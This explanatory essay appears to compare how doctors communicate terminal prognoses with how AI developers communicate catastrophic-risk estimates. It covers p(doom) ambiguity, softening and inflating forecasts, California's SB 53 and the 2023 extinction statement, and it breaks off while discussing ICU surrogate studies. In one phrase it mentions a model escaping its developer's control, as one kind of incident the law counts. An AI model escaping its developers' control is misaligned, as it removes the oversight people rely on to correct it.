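# How to tell decision makers about uncertain catastrophic risks from AI: lessons from medical prognosis

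## How a forecast of disaster reaches the person who must act

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can decide what to do. Doctors do it when they tell a patient with incurable cancer how long the patient is likely to live. The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar task. Many of them think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some put the chance at 10% or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported one such estimate from a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic. Legislators, officials and investors have begun to ask what such numbers mean. Like patients and their relatives, these decision makers must act, for themselves or for others, on a forecast they usually cannot check.

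### Subjective probability and calibration

A subjective probability is a number from 0% to 100% that expresses how strongly a person expects an event. It does not require a record of past cases. Someone drawing blindly from a bag of four red marbles and one blue should give red an 80% chance, and can check that figure by counting the marbles. A woman who gives herself a 60% chance of going to a party tonight has nothing to count, but her estimate still has meaning because it implies how she should bet. If she could stake a prize on either her going or a coin landing heads, she should choose her going. Every estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is likewise made without anything to count.

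A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the forecaster may have been mistaken or merely unlucky. People who study forecasts therefore measure calibration across many forecasts, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster is one whose 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities.

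Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues tested cancer specialists this way in *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005). For each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, the specialists estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live, as the worst case, middle prediction and best case. If the specialists were well calibrated, about a tenth of the patients should have died before their worst-case date, and a tenth did. Calibration is only part of skill, because a doctor who gave every patient the average figures for the disease would also be well calibrated, but would tell patients nothing about their own case. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to score them.

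### Catastrophe, extinction and p(doom)

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and people differ widely on how large. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a fairly low threshold. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An earlier draft used 100 people instead of 50, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

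An existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a catastrophe without being existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A permanent seizure of control by AI systems would be existential even if everyone lived through it. Extinction would kill roughly 160 million times as many people as an event that just met the California threshold, but a company could truthfully call either one "catastrophic", so a percentage is of little use until the listener knows which harm it refers to.

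People in the field often reduce all this to "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Isaac King (2024) argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term is actively harmful, partly because people use it for different quantities. Some mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, others within 80 to 200. Others mean the chance that, if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), everyone dies soon afterwards. That condition can change the number a good deal. For example, a researcher might think it 50% likely that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, and 20% likely that it would then kill everyone. Her conditional figure is 20% and her figure for the whole sequence of events is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and she could honestly give either as her p(doom).

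A reader of King's essay imagined a conversation between two people who agree but think they are far apart, because their numbers refer to different outcomes. One says 90%, meaning that people will probably lose control of their future. The other says 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone, though he also thinks the loss of control is very likely. A participant in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, described the opposite mistake by comparing such numbers to averages. Two people who each report an average of seven will assume that they agree, even if they averaged quite different things.

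### From the truth to the decision

*Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, a review for cancer doctors, divides a prognosis into foreseeing, which is the doctor's silent estimate, and foretelling, which is what the doctor tells the patient. Lamont and Christakis (2001) made both parts measurable in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*. The formulated prognosis was the doctor's best estimate, given to the researchers, and the communicated prognosis was the estimate the doctor would give to a patient who insisted on one.

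The truth comes before these two steps, and the listener's understanding and action come after them. The table illustrates this five-part chain with two invented cases.

| Step | A patient | A legislator |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | 40% of patients in this condition die within a year | Nobody knows |
| What the forecaster believes | 30% | A 10% chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
| What the forecaster says | "Perhaps one in five" | "There are serious risks, and we are working on them" |
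| What the decision maker understands | "I'm stronger than most, so one in ten" | "A small risk, in good hands" |
| What the decision maker does | Puts off making a will | Votes against an inspection law |

Three errors of ten percentage points each left the patient acting on a quarter of the real risk, even though the doctor made no large mistake and told no great lie. The review calls such patients "twice removed from the truth", counting only the doctor's two errors. Lamont and Christakis found both errors among doctors of hospice patients, who overestimated how long their patients would live and would have told them an even longer time.

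A patient will either die within the year or not, so a forecast about a one-time event like this is fairly judged by whether it gives the probability that the available evidence best supports. For the patient, that probability comes from earlier people with the same illness, but for AI, researchers disagree even about what should count as evidence.

Listeners can misunderstand a forecast even when the speaker gives an exact number. Axios explained that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The outsiders may be interpreting the number correctly, because a probability already includes the speaker's uncertainty. If a researcher would bet at 10%, the outsiders have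 understood the forecast. A researcher who only means that they have no idea should say so.

The last step is the decision, and people who fully understand a forecast may still choose differently. Of two patients with a 40% risk of death, one may want every available treatment while the other wants to go home. So a decision that looks foolish to others is weak evidence that somebody misled the person who made it.

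### Softening, inflating and honest error

Softening a risk means stating it as smaller, vaguer or more distant than the speaker believes it to be, and inflating it means stating it as larger, nearer or more certain. Neither depends on how things turn out. Suppose a doctor expects a patient to live six months but says three, to be on the safe side. If the patient dies after three months, the doctor has still inflated the danger and was right only by accident. If the doctor had said six, the forecast would have been wrong but honest, because the error was in what the doctor believed.

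A speaker can usually soften a forecast without saying anything false, by leaving out the number or the date. According to *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, cancer doctors have learned from professional norms to give prognoses in stages, optimistically and without specific times. A forecaster who believes the risk lies between 1% and 30% can say "at least 1%", which is true but softens the forecast heavily. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* saw the appeal of giving only the low figure, since it is easier to argue for and may be enough to justify whatever the speaker is proposing. But readers never learn the actual estimate, and the lowest number is the one they remember.

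Exaggerating a risk can be as easy as understating it. A campaigner who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, but tells a crowd that AI will kill them all within ten years, has exaggerated how bad the outcome would be, how soon it would come and how certain it is.

Researchers can detect honest error by comparing many estimates with outcomes, but to detect softening they need to compare what a person believes about an event with what the same person says about it in public, whatever the outcome. Anyone who knows both could therefore look for softening about AI today, while a test of the beliefs themselves would have to wait for events. The remedies also differ. The review recommends survival tables and statistical models to doctors who misjudge how long patients will live, but a better model doesn't help a doctor who already has an accurate estimate and won't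 share it.

California's law makes nearly the same distinction. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption should cover a careful forecast that proves wrong, but not a deliberate understatement. It is harder to say how vague a statement must be before it misleads.

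### What a factor of ten is worth

Softening a forecast matters most when it changes what somebody does. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit loss by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. If the chance of the loss without the measure is p, the measure lowers it by 0.1p, so the expected saving (the average over many such cases) is 0.1p × 1,000, or 100p units.

| Risk without the measure | Risk with it | Expected saving | Cost | Result |
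|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.1 units | 1 unit | Not worth taking |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1 unit | 1 unit | Breaks even |
| 10% | 9% | 10 units | 1 unit | Well worth taking |

An adviser who believes the risk is 10% but tells a minister it is "well under 1%" reverses the decision. Saying 5% does not, because both 5% and 10% are far above the break-even point. If the same measure cost 7 units, though, saying 5% would also reverse the decision, because the expected saving is 10 units at a 10% risk but only 5 at a 5% risk. Exaggeration can also lead to the wrong decision. If the adviser believes the risk is 0.5%, the original measure is expected to save only half of what it costs, but saying 5% makes it appear to save five times its cost. How exact a forecast has to be depends on the choice the listener faces, and the forecaster often does not know what that choice is.

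This calculation leaves out a good deal. Most people would give up more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, and few would agree on how many units to assign to the end of humanity. A larger loss also justifies acting at a lower probability. If the loss were 1,000,000 units, a risk of 0.001% would be enough to justify the measure. The exact probability of extinction still matters when the remedy is expensive, and a halt to advanced AI would cost far more than one unit.

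### The 2023 extinction statement

One of the most prominent warnings about AI gave no probability of disaster. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

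The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short on purpose. The statement's introduction explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign without revealing their estimates. The statement also gives no date and doesn't describe how extinction would come about. These omissions are not softening, since a signatory could believe every word and had stated no figure below their own estimate. But a legislator who read the statement could not have told which row of the table applied.

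The Center then headlined its press release with a stronger claim, that the risk was "on scale with nuclear war". The signatories had ranked AI beside nuclear war as a priority, which even a small chance of so great a loss might justify. The headline compared the size of the two risks, so people who read only the headline came away with a claim that the signatories had not endorsed.

### Why medicine is worth a look

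Like an estimate of AI risk, a doctor's estimate of survival is uncertain and grave, and people ask for it because they have something to decide. These similarities make both estimates hard to communicate. Dying patients often ask, "How long have I got, Doc?", according to UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients*. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a review of the research, reports that the vast majority of patients whose cancer has spread want to know what to expect. Yet about half of patients with advanced cancer do not know their prognosis.

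Their decisions also have thresholds. In the United States, early trials of cancer drugs typically accept only patients expected to live at least two or three months, and hospice programmes, which offer comfort instead of a cure, typically accept only those expected to live six months at most. A doctor who believes a patient has five months left but says nine can steer the patient away from hospice care, much as the minister's adviser could cause a worthwhile measure to be rejected.

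In medicine, unlike in AI, researchers can examine the whole chain from forecast to outcome. They can ask a doctor for a private estimate, ask what the doctor would tell the patient, ask the patient what she believes, and record the treatment she chooses and the date of her death. Unlike AI companies, doctors also have thousands of earlier cases to learn from and did not create the danger they are forecasting. These two differences could weaken the comparison and will need testing after the medical evidence is presented.

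## Hospice doctors who expected too long and would have said longer

In 1996 Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont, two researchers at the University of Chicago, telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to a hospice. They tried to cover every patient admitted to five Chicago hospice programmes over 130 days. Each call took about four minutes, and the researchers then tracked when the patients died. They published two papers from the survey, one on how long the doctors expected the patients to live and one on what they would have told them. The cancer patients in the later paper were about two-thirds of the patients in the earlier one, so the papers can't independently confirm each other.

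### What the doctors believed

*Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compared 468 forecasts from 343 doctors with the patients' dates of death. Half of the patients died within 24 days. The doctors refused to give the researchers a forecast for only 18 of 504 patients.

A forecast counted as accurate if the patient's actual survival was between 0.67 and 1.33 times the predicted survival. If a doctor predicted 30 days, for example, the patient had to live between 20 and 40 days. Only 20% of the forecasts were accurate, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Widening the range to between half and double the predicted survival raised the share of accurate forecasts to 34%, but 55% were still too optimistic.

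On average, the doctors predicted that patients would live 5.3 times as long as they did. That number overstates the typical error, because a few patients who die within days can dominate an average of ratios. Suppose a doctor predicts 30 days for two patients, and one lives 10 days while the other lives 50. The forecasts are right on average, but the ratios of predicted to actual survival are 3 and 0.6, which average 1.8. Medians are less sensitive to such cases. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) gives the doctors' median prediction as 77 days, which is still 3.2 times the median survival.

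The 20% also needs careful interpretation, because survival times vary so widely that even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong. Stockler and colleagues found that survival among their newly referred cancer patients closely followed an exponential curve, so about half of the remaining patients died in each period equal to the median survival. If the median is m, the share of patients still alive at time t is 2^(−t/m). A doctor who knew the median exactly and always predicted it would be accurate for 2^(−0.67) − 2^(−1.33) of the patients, or 23%, too optimistic for 37% and too pessimistic for 40%.

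Hospice survival in Chicago roughly followed this curve. The middle half of the patients lived between 12 and 58 days, compared with 10 and 48 on the curve. So the doctors' 20% accuracy is barely worse than the ideal forecaster's 23%, and the real evidence against them is that 63% of their predictions were too long and only 17% were too short.

Christakis and Lamont also found that doctors who knew a patient better made worse forecasts. The doctors had known their patients for three years on average, and each additional year raised the odds of an over-pessimistic forecast, relative to an accurate one, by 12%. Doctors who had examined the patient more recently also had higher odds of being too pessimistic. Christakis and Lamont suggested that doctors with less contact may be less personally invested in the outcome, and proposed second opinions from disinterested colleagues.

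In a commentary printed with the paper, Julia Smith gave the explanation most people would give, that doctors grow attached to their patients and hate to admit that death is near. She remembered being optimistic with a woman who had advanced breast cancer and had come into hospital with internal bleeding. Smith did not bring up resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten her. That night the woman went into shock and ended up on a breathing tube in intensive care, which angered her husband.

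But attachment of that kind should make forecasts too long, and both measured effects concern forecasts that were too short. They are therefore not evidence that closeness made the Chicago doctors more hopeful. The effect may also not be general. Gwilliam and colleagues, in one of the 42 studies that White and colleagues reviewed, found that accuracy did not depend on how long the clinician had known the patient.

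Experience mattered more clearly in Chicago. The quarter of doctors with the most years in practice had 63% lower odds of making an over-optimistic forecast than other doctors, and 78% lower odds of making an over-pessimistic one. Most doctors (74%) called themselves optimists, but this made no important difference to their forecasts.

### What the doctors would have said

Lamont and Christakis studied the 326 cancer patients from the same survey. The interviewer asked each doctor how long they expected the patient to live and what estimate they would give if the patient or family insisted on one. There were twenty other questions, taking about two minutes, between the two questions, and the interviewer reminded doctors of their earlier answer only if they asked. Both estimates could be compared for 300 patients.

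| What the doctor would tell an insistent patient | Patients | Share | Doctor's own estimate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer time than the doctor believed | 85 | 28.3% | 81 days |
| No specific time | 68 | 22.7% | 92 days |
| The time the doctor believed | 111 | 37.0% | 117 days |
| A shorter time than the doctor believed | 36 | 12.0% | 128 days |

Doctors would have been frank with 37% of the patients and given a different figure to 40.3%. Of the altered figures, 70.2% were rosier than the doctor's belief, by a median of 31 days. The rest were gloomier, by a median of 19 days. If refusing to give a figure counts as softening the forecast, the doctors would have softened it for 51% of the patients and overstated the danger for 12%. They also tended to add time for the patients they thought would die soonest, although chance could explain some of the small differences in the last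 column.

Median survival was 26 days. The doctors' median estimate was 75 days, 2.9 times as long, and the median they would have told patients was 90 days, 1.2 times their estimate and 3.5 times actual survival. Of the 64-day gap between survival and what patients would have been told, 49 days (77%) came from what the doctors believed and 15 days (23%) from the difference between what they believed and what they would have said. If every doctor had been perfectly candid, the typical patient would still have heard a figure nearly three times too long, before any misunderstanding of their own.

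This calculation is rough. The 90-day median covers only the 232 patients whose doctors would have named a time and leaves out the 68 who would have heard no figure, so it may understate the problem with what doctors would have told patients. Lamont and Christakis also pointed out that 15 days is a substantial addition for people who have 26 left. Still, only a very different calculation would make what doctors would have said a larger problem in this group than what they expected.

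Forgetting their earlier answer is unlikely to explain the doctors' discrepancies. Forgetful doctors should miss in both directions about equally, and 121 tosses of a fair coin would almost never split 85 to 36. A more serious limit is that nobody observed a conversation. The doctors told a stranger on the telephone what they would say to an imagined patient who insisted, and they might say something different at a real bedside. Some might soften the estimate further when facing a frightened family, while others might give their honest figure when asked directly.

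Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of withholding a figure rather than giving it frankly. The evidence suggests that confidence doesn't track accuracy, so low confidence seems a poor reason to withhold an estimate. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, a study of 200 outpatients, the doctors' confidence had no significant association with whether they were right.

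The most experienced quarter of the Chicago doctors had been the best forecasters, but they had nearly three times the odds of giving patients no estimate. Lamont and Christakis suggested that long practice may have taught these doctors to distrust all such predictions, or that they may have kept the habits of their training in the 1950s and 1960s, when many doctors concealed even the diagnosis of cancer.

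### Why doctors hold back

The Chicago interviewers never asked the doctors why their two answers differed. The best evidence on motives comes from *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* (Christakis and Iwashyna, 1998), which analysed survey replies from 697 American internists (specialists in adult medicine). The typical internist had been asked "How long do I have to live?" ten times in the past year, and the typical cancer or blood specialist a hundred times. Yet 57% thought they had too little training in prognosis, compared with 7% for diagnosis.

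About 90% of the internists believed that doctors should avoid being too specific in predictions to patients, and 80% thought that patients expect too much certainty. Half thought their patients might lose confidence in them after a wrong prognosis. Fewer (29%) thought that colleagues would lose confidence in them, and only 17% said they would lose confidence in a colleague who made the same mistake.

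Fear of blame explains vagueness better than it explains optimism. Nearly all of the internists (96%) felt obliged to explain themselves when a patient did unexpectedly badly, but only 67% did when a patient did unexpectedly well. A doctor who cared only about avoiding such conversations should therefore predict too short a survival rather than too long. Yet three-quarters of the internists sometimes found it helpful to make a prognosis sound more positive, while about a third sometimes found it helpful to make it sound more negative. When patients were already optimistic, 64% of the doctors reinforced the optimism, while 5% reinforced pessimism. Something besides self-protection must explain this, most likely the belief, held by 86%, that an upbeat attitude often helps in talking to patients.

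Even doctors who try to speak plainly may disagree about what their words mean. Christakis and Iwashyna asked doctors how many weeks a "terminal" patient should have left on average. The answers ranged from 1 to 75 weeks and clustered around 8 and 24. All of this was self-reported by the 53% of doctors who answered the survey, and we can't tell from it which motive influenced any particular doctor in Chicago.

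### Whether doctors are optimists in general

In a 1999 commentary on *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn disputed the idea that doctors tend to be too optimistic. They used data from SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, in which 484 doctors estimated the chance that each of 1,757 patients with advanced cancer would survive two months and six months. The average estimates were almost identical to the shares of patients who survived. When a doctor's estimate differed substantially from a statistical model's, it was as likely to be more pessimistic as more optimistic. A year earlier, Christakis and Iwashyna had cited other work from SUPPORT as evidence that doctors were systematically too pessimistic.

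Zhong and Lynn suggested several reasons for the disagreement with the hospice studies. Hospice patients are very close to death, so an error of a few weeks is a large multiple of the time they have left. The SUPPORT doctors also gave a probability of surviving to a fixed date, so they could say 50% if they were unsure. The Chicago doctors had to name a single length of time, which gave them no way to show how unsure they were.

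Studying only patients referred to hospice could also distort the results in either direction. The six-month limit for hospice care keeps out the patients whose doctors are most hopeful. Christakis and Lamont also had to leave out 51 patients who died before the researchers heard of them, and whose doctors had probably expected them to live longer. Both exclusions should make doctors look less optimistic than they are. On the other hand, patients often enter hospice during a crisis, so a sample of new arrivals includes many people whose condition has just worsened.

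A late referral does not prove that the doctor expected the patient to live longer. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* followed Dutch patients who qualified for end-of-life care because a doctor had judged that they would live less than 90 days. That judgement was right for 88% of them, but median survival was 15 days. Some of those doctors may have known for weeks that their patients were near death and acted late. The Chicago study is stronger evidence of what doctors expected because each doctor estimated how long the patient would live.

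If closeness to death causes the doctors' optimism, they should be less optimistic about patients with longer to live. Stockler and colleagues applied the Chicago test of accuracy to their new patients in Sydney, and the 200 outpatients allow another comparison. *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* covers people whose doctors were no longer trying to cure them.

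| Patients | Median survival | Accurate | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hospice patients | 24 days | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Head and neck cancer, no longer curable | 3 months | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| Outpatients with advanced cancer | 7.6 months | 33.5% | 23% | 43.5% |
| New patients with incurable cancer, Sydney | 12 months | 29% | 35% | 39% |

(The Sydney shares add up to slightly more than 100% in the original.) The comparison is loose because the clinics and cancers differ, but the tendency towards optimism disappears among patients who have more than a few months to live. It may reverse over longer periods. According to *Improving Outcomes in Urological Surgery for the Elderly*, a 2025 review, doctors and nurses mostly underestimate older patients' chances of surviving ten years.

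Surgeons also tend to be too pessimistic. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, could compare predicted and actual deaths soon after surgery in six studies. In five of them, surgeons overestimated the risk by factors of roughly 1.5 to 2.2. In one of the five, surgeons had given a single risk of death for each of 5,099 patients without saying over what period. The predicted death rate was 64% higher than the actual rate at 30 days but less than a third of the actual rate at five years, so the same forecast could seem alarmist or complacent depending on the period a reader assumed.

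Most of this pattern would appear if doctors' estimates clustered around a middling value. They would be too long for patients with weeks to live, too short for patients with years, and too high for a small risk of dying in surgery. This explanation fits the results but is only a guess. If it is right, the hospice doctors' error is little evidence about whether doctors are hopeful by temperament.

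Later research mostly agrees with the Chicago result, at least for patients near death. Among the studies in White and colleagues' review that collected forecasts as a length of time, the median forecast was too long in 13 comparisons and too short in five. The largest underestimate, 86 days for 739 patients, looks like an error in the review's table, because White and colleagues elsewhere describe the same doctors as overly optimistic, as does *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer*. The other four underestimates were two weeks or less. The 13 overestimates include both Chicago papers, which share patients, so the count slightly overstates the imbalance.

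The pooled data gave a median forecast of 44 days against 25 days of actual survival. That is about 1.8 times too long, a much smaller error than in the Chicago study, but White and colleagues warned against relying on the figure because the studies differed so much. They also found some support for Zhong and Lynn's point about the form of the question. In a study by Hui and colleagues, doctors and nurses were more accurate when they gave probabilities of survival than when they estimated its length, at every period from 24 hours to six months. The scoring was fairly lenient, though, since a probability counted as correct if it was at least 70% for someone who survived the period or at most 30% for someone who didn't.

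The most direct test for patients earlier in their illness is *Accuracy of oncologists’ estimates of expected survival time in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which pooled seven studies to check the claim that cancer specialists overestimate survival. The specialists' estimates were reasonably well calibrated across groups of patients but not very accurate for individuals. Results still vary between studies. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, 33 specialists gave a median estimate of 12 months for 222 patients, whose median survival was 9 months.

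In the newest hospital data, doctors again overestimated survival. Shiraishi, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, studied 357 patients at a Japanese hospital whose doctors had decided to stop treating the cancer. The doctors' median estimate was 45 days. Median survival was 26 days, the same as among Chicago's cancer patients three decades earlier. Doctors with more than ten years' experience did no better than the rest. The estimates came from medical records, so they may mix what the doctors believed with what they were willing to write down. For another 119 patients, the doctor had written only something like "short prognosis", which the researchers could not convert into days.

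The Japanese doctors' main error was failing to predict deaths that were close. They predicted death within three weeks for only 59 of the 158 patients (37%) who died in that time. When they did predict it, they were right 74% of the time. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients, found similar rates for death within a week. Doctors predicted 37% of these deaths, and 77% of those predictions were correct. So families should take it seriously when a doctor says that death is very near, but the absence of a warning is poor evidence that the patient has more time.

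In 2000 Colin Murray Parkes, who had reported similar optimism among doctors in 1972, wrote in another commentary on the Chicago study that halving every prediction would have made them marginally more accurate. He urged doctors to stop guessing and use tested checklists instead. One he recommended, the palliative prognostic index, scores how active patients are, how much they eat, and whether they have swelling, breathlessness or delirium. Shiraishi and colleagues tested the same checklist, and it identified 55 of the 99 deaths within three weeks that the doctors had missed. But among patients who lived longer than three weeks, the share wrongly flagged rose from 11% with the doctors alone to 34% when a warning from either the doctor or the checklist was enough.

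## Patients and families who heard better odds than they were given

The Chicago researchers asked doctors what they believed and what they would say, but did not ask patients what they understood. Other researchers have asked people with incurable cancer and the families of patients in intensive care. Many of them expected a much better outcome than their doctors did. Some were wrong about what the doctor thought, while others knew and disagreed.

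### Patients who thought chemotherapy might cure them

*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy could extend these patients' lives by weeks or months and ease their symptoms, but could not cure them. Interviewers telephoned them four to seven months after diagnosis, reminded them of their talks with their doctors, and asked, "how likely did you think it was that chemotherapy would … cure your cancer?"

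Among the patients with lung cancer, 69% did not give the right answer, which was "not at all likely". Among those with colorectal cancer, 81% did not. These shares include people who said they didn't know and people who thought a cure only "a little likely". Counting "a little likely" as wrong is strict, but even a small hope of cure can decide whether someone accepts treatment. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients with advanced cancer would take a toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but not for a substantially longer life without a cure.

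Education made no significant difference to whether patients gave a wrong answer. But when Weeks and colleagues counted only "very likely" as wrong, college graduates' odds of being wrong were about half those of people who hadn't finished high school. More educated patients seem to have still hoped for a cure but been less likely to expect one. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were mistaken more often than white patients, and differences in education and income did not explain this.

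The most awkward finding concerns the doctors whose communication patients rated highest. Patients rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave them as much information as they wanted, encouraged questions and treated them with respect.

| Patient's rating of the doctors' communication | Mistaken about a cure, lung cancer | Mistaken about a cure, colorectal cancer |
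|---|---|---|
| Below 80 out of 100 | 61% | 72% |
| 80 to 99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjustment for other differences, patients who gave their doctors a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of being mistaken compared with those who gave a score below 80. The shares who were mistaken differ by only 13 percentage points, a smaller gap than the odds ratio might suggest.

Weeks and colleagues suggest that doctors seem to be better communicators when they sound more optimistic about chemotherapy. That may be right, but hopeful patients may also rate both the doctor and the drug highly. Nobody recorded the consultations, so the survey can't separate these explanations. Under either explanation, a listener's satisfaction doesn't show whether they understood the forecast, and most of the patients who gave low scores were mistaken too.

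Doctors are unlikely to have hidden the prognosis, because other research has found that cancer specialists usually tell patients when a disease is incurable. Weeks and colleagues cite a study in which researchers observed doctors and patients together. Both moved quickly from the prognosis to treatment options and schedules, and the patients came away with false optimism. Telling patients that their disease is incurable may have little effect if the rest of the appointment is about when treatment starts.

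In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol raised a different objection, that patients may answer such questions to express a positive attitude rather than to estimate their chances. Weeks and colleagues had already acknowledged that some patients may have sounded more hopeful than they felt.

Newer surveys differ widely on how many patients think a cure is possible or likely. In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer* (2026), only 17% of patients and 9% of their caregivers thought the cancer would probably be "cured completely". *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* (2025) reports that 98 of 201 patients with advanced cancer (49%) believed it could be cured. Wording explains some of this variation, since more people will say a cure is possible than likely, but it can't explain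 all of it. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* (2024), 78% of patients with inoperable lung cancer put their chance of a cure above 50%, while 75% of the doctors' ratings were at or below 50%.

The right answer may also be changing. Subramaniam, Bui and colleagues (2025, *Curability of metastatic cancer*) surveyed 126 cancer specialists, most of them in Australia, and 82% thought that patients whose cancer has spread can be cured, though they were not saying that the typical patient will be. Someone who now calls a cure "a little likely" may therefore be repeating their doctor's opinion.

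### Grim numbers that sounded milder

Weeks and colleagues did not know what the doctors had said. In 2012, Lucas Zier and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same 16 statements to 80 surrogates. Surrogates are the relatives and friends who decide for patients too ill to decide for themselves. According to The Hospitalist's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*, the statements ranged from "He will definitely survive" to "He will definitely not survive", and three of them gave percentages. The surrogates marked what each statement meant as a chance of survival from 0% to 100%. All the statements described hypothetical patients, not the surrogates' own relatives or friends.

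The surrogates' median interpretation of "90% chance of surviving" was 90%. For "5% chance of surviving" the median was 15%, and a quarter of the surrogates put it at 40% or more. Only 12 of the 80 interpreted all three percentages accurately. Optimism explains this pattern better than trouble with percentages. The surrogates had almost no room to guess below 5%, so some of the errors on that statement had to be upwards, but they had plenty of room to guess below 90% and few did.

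Real patients show a similar pattern. *Exploring perceptual disparities* compared colorectal cancer patients' views of their disease with those of their doctors and nurses. Among the patients whom treatment could no longer cure, 74 had disease that was under control, and 60 of them knew it. Another 58 had disease that was getting worse. Only 21 of them knew it, and another 21 thought it was under control.

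This bias may matter less for some forecasts about AI. A 10% chance of catastrophe is a 90% chance of avoiding one, and the surrogates in Zier's study read that kind of statement correctly. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% has more reason to expect listeners to think the risk is lower than stated.

### Misunderstanding and disbelief

A listener's estimate can differ from the doctor's because the listener misunderstands the doctor, disagrees, or both. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, give the example of a doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of surviving a year. The patient's surrogate thinks the doctor's estimate is 50%, and personally believes the chance is 90%. Of the 70-point gap between doctor and surrogate, 30 points are misunderstanding and 40 are disagreement. Repeating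 the forecast more clearly could remove the 30 points, but the surrogate might still add 40 points to whatever the doctor said.

*Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (White, Ernecoff and colleagues, 2016) measured both parts at four intensive care units in San Francisco, with 229 surrogates and 99 doctors of 174 patients. On a patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the doctor marked the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay. Within an hour, and without seeing that answer, the surrogates marked their own estimate and their guess of the doctor's. Douglas White was also the senior researcher on Zier's study, but he is not the White who reviewed doctors' predictions of survival.

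The researchers looked for gaps of at least 20 points, because an earlier study had found that patients became much less willing to stay on life support when their prognosis worsened by that much. They found such a gap for 122 surrogates (53%), of whom 98 were more optimistic than the doctor and 24 more pessimistic.

| Source of the gap | Surrogates |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the doctor's estimate and also disagreed with it | 65 |
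| Only misjudged the doctor's estimate | 38 |
| Only disagreed with the doctor's estimate | 7 |
| Data missing | 12 |

Of the 110 surrogates with complete data, 103 misjudged the doctor's estimate, and 72 gave an estimate of their own that differed from what they thought the doctor's was. The first figure overstates how common misunderstanding was, because any difference counted, even a guess of 42% when the doctor had marked 40%. The second is more informative, because surrogates who accepted what they took to be the doctor's view only had to mark the same place twice. About two-thirds of the 110 therefore knew that they disagreed with the doctor. According to a summary by White's employer, UPMC, the surrogates' guesses of the doctor's estimate generally fell between the actual estimate and their own.

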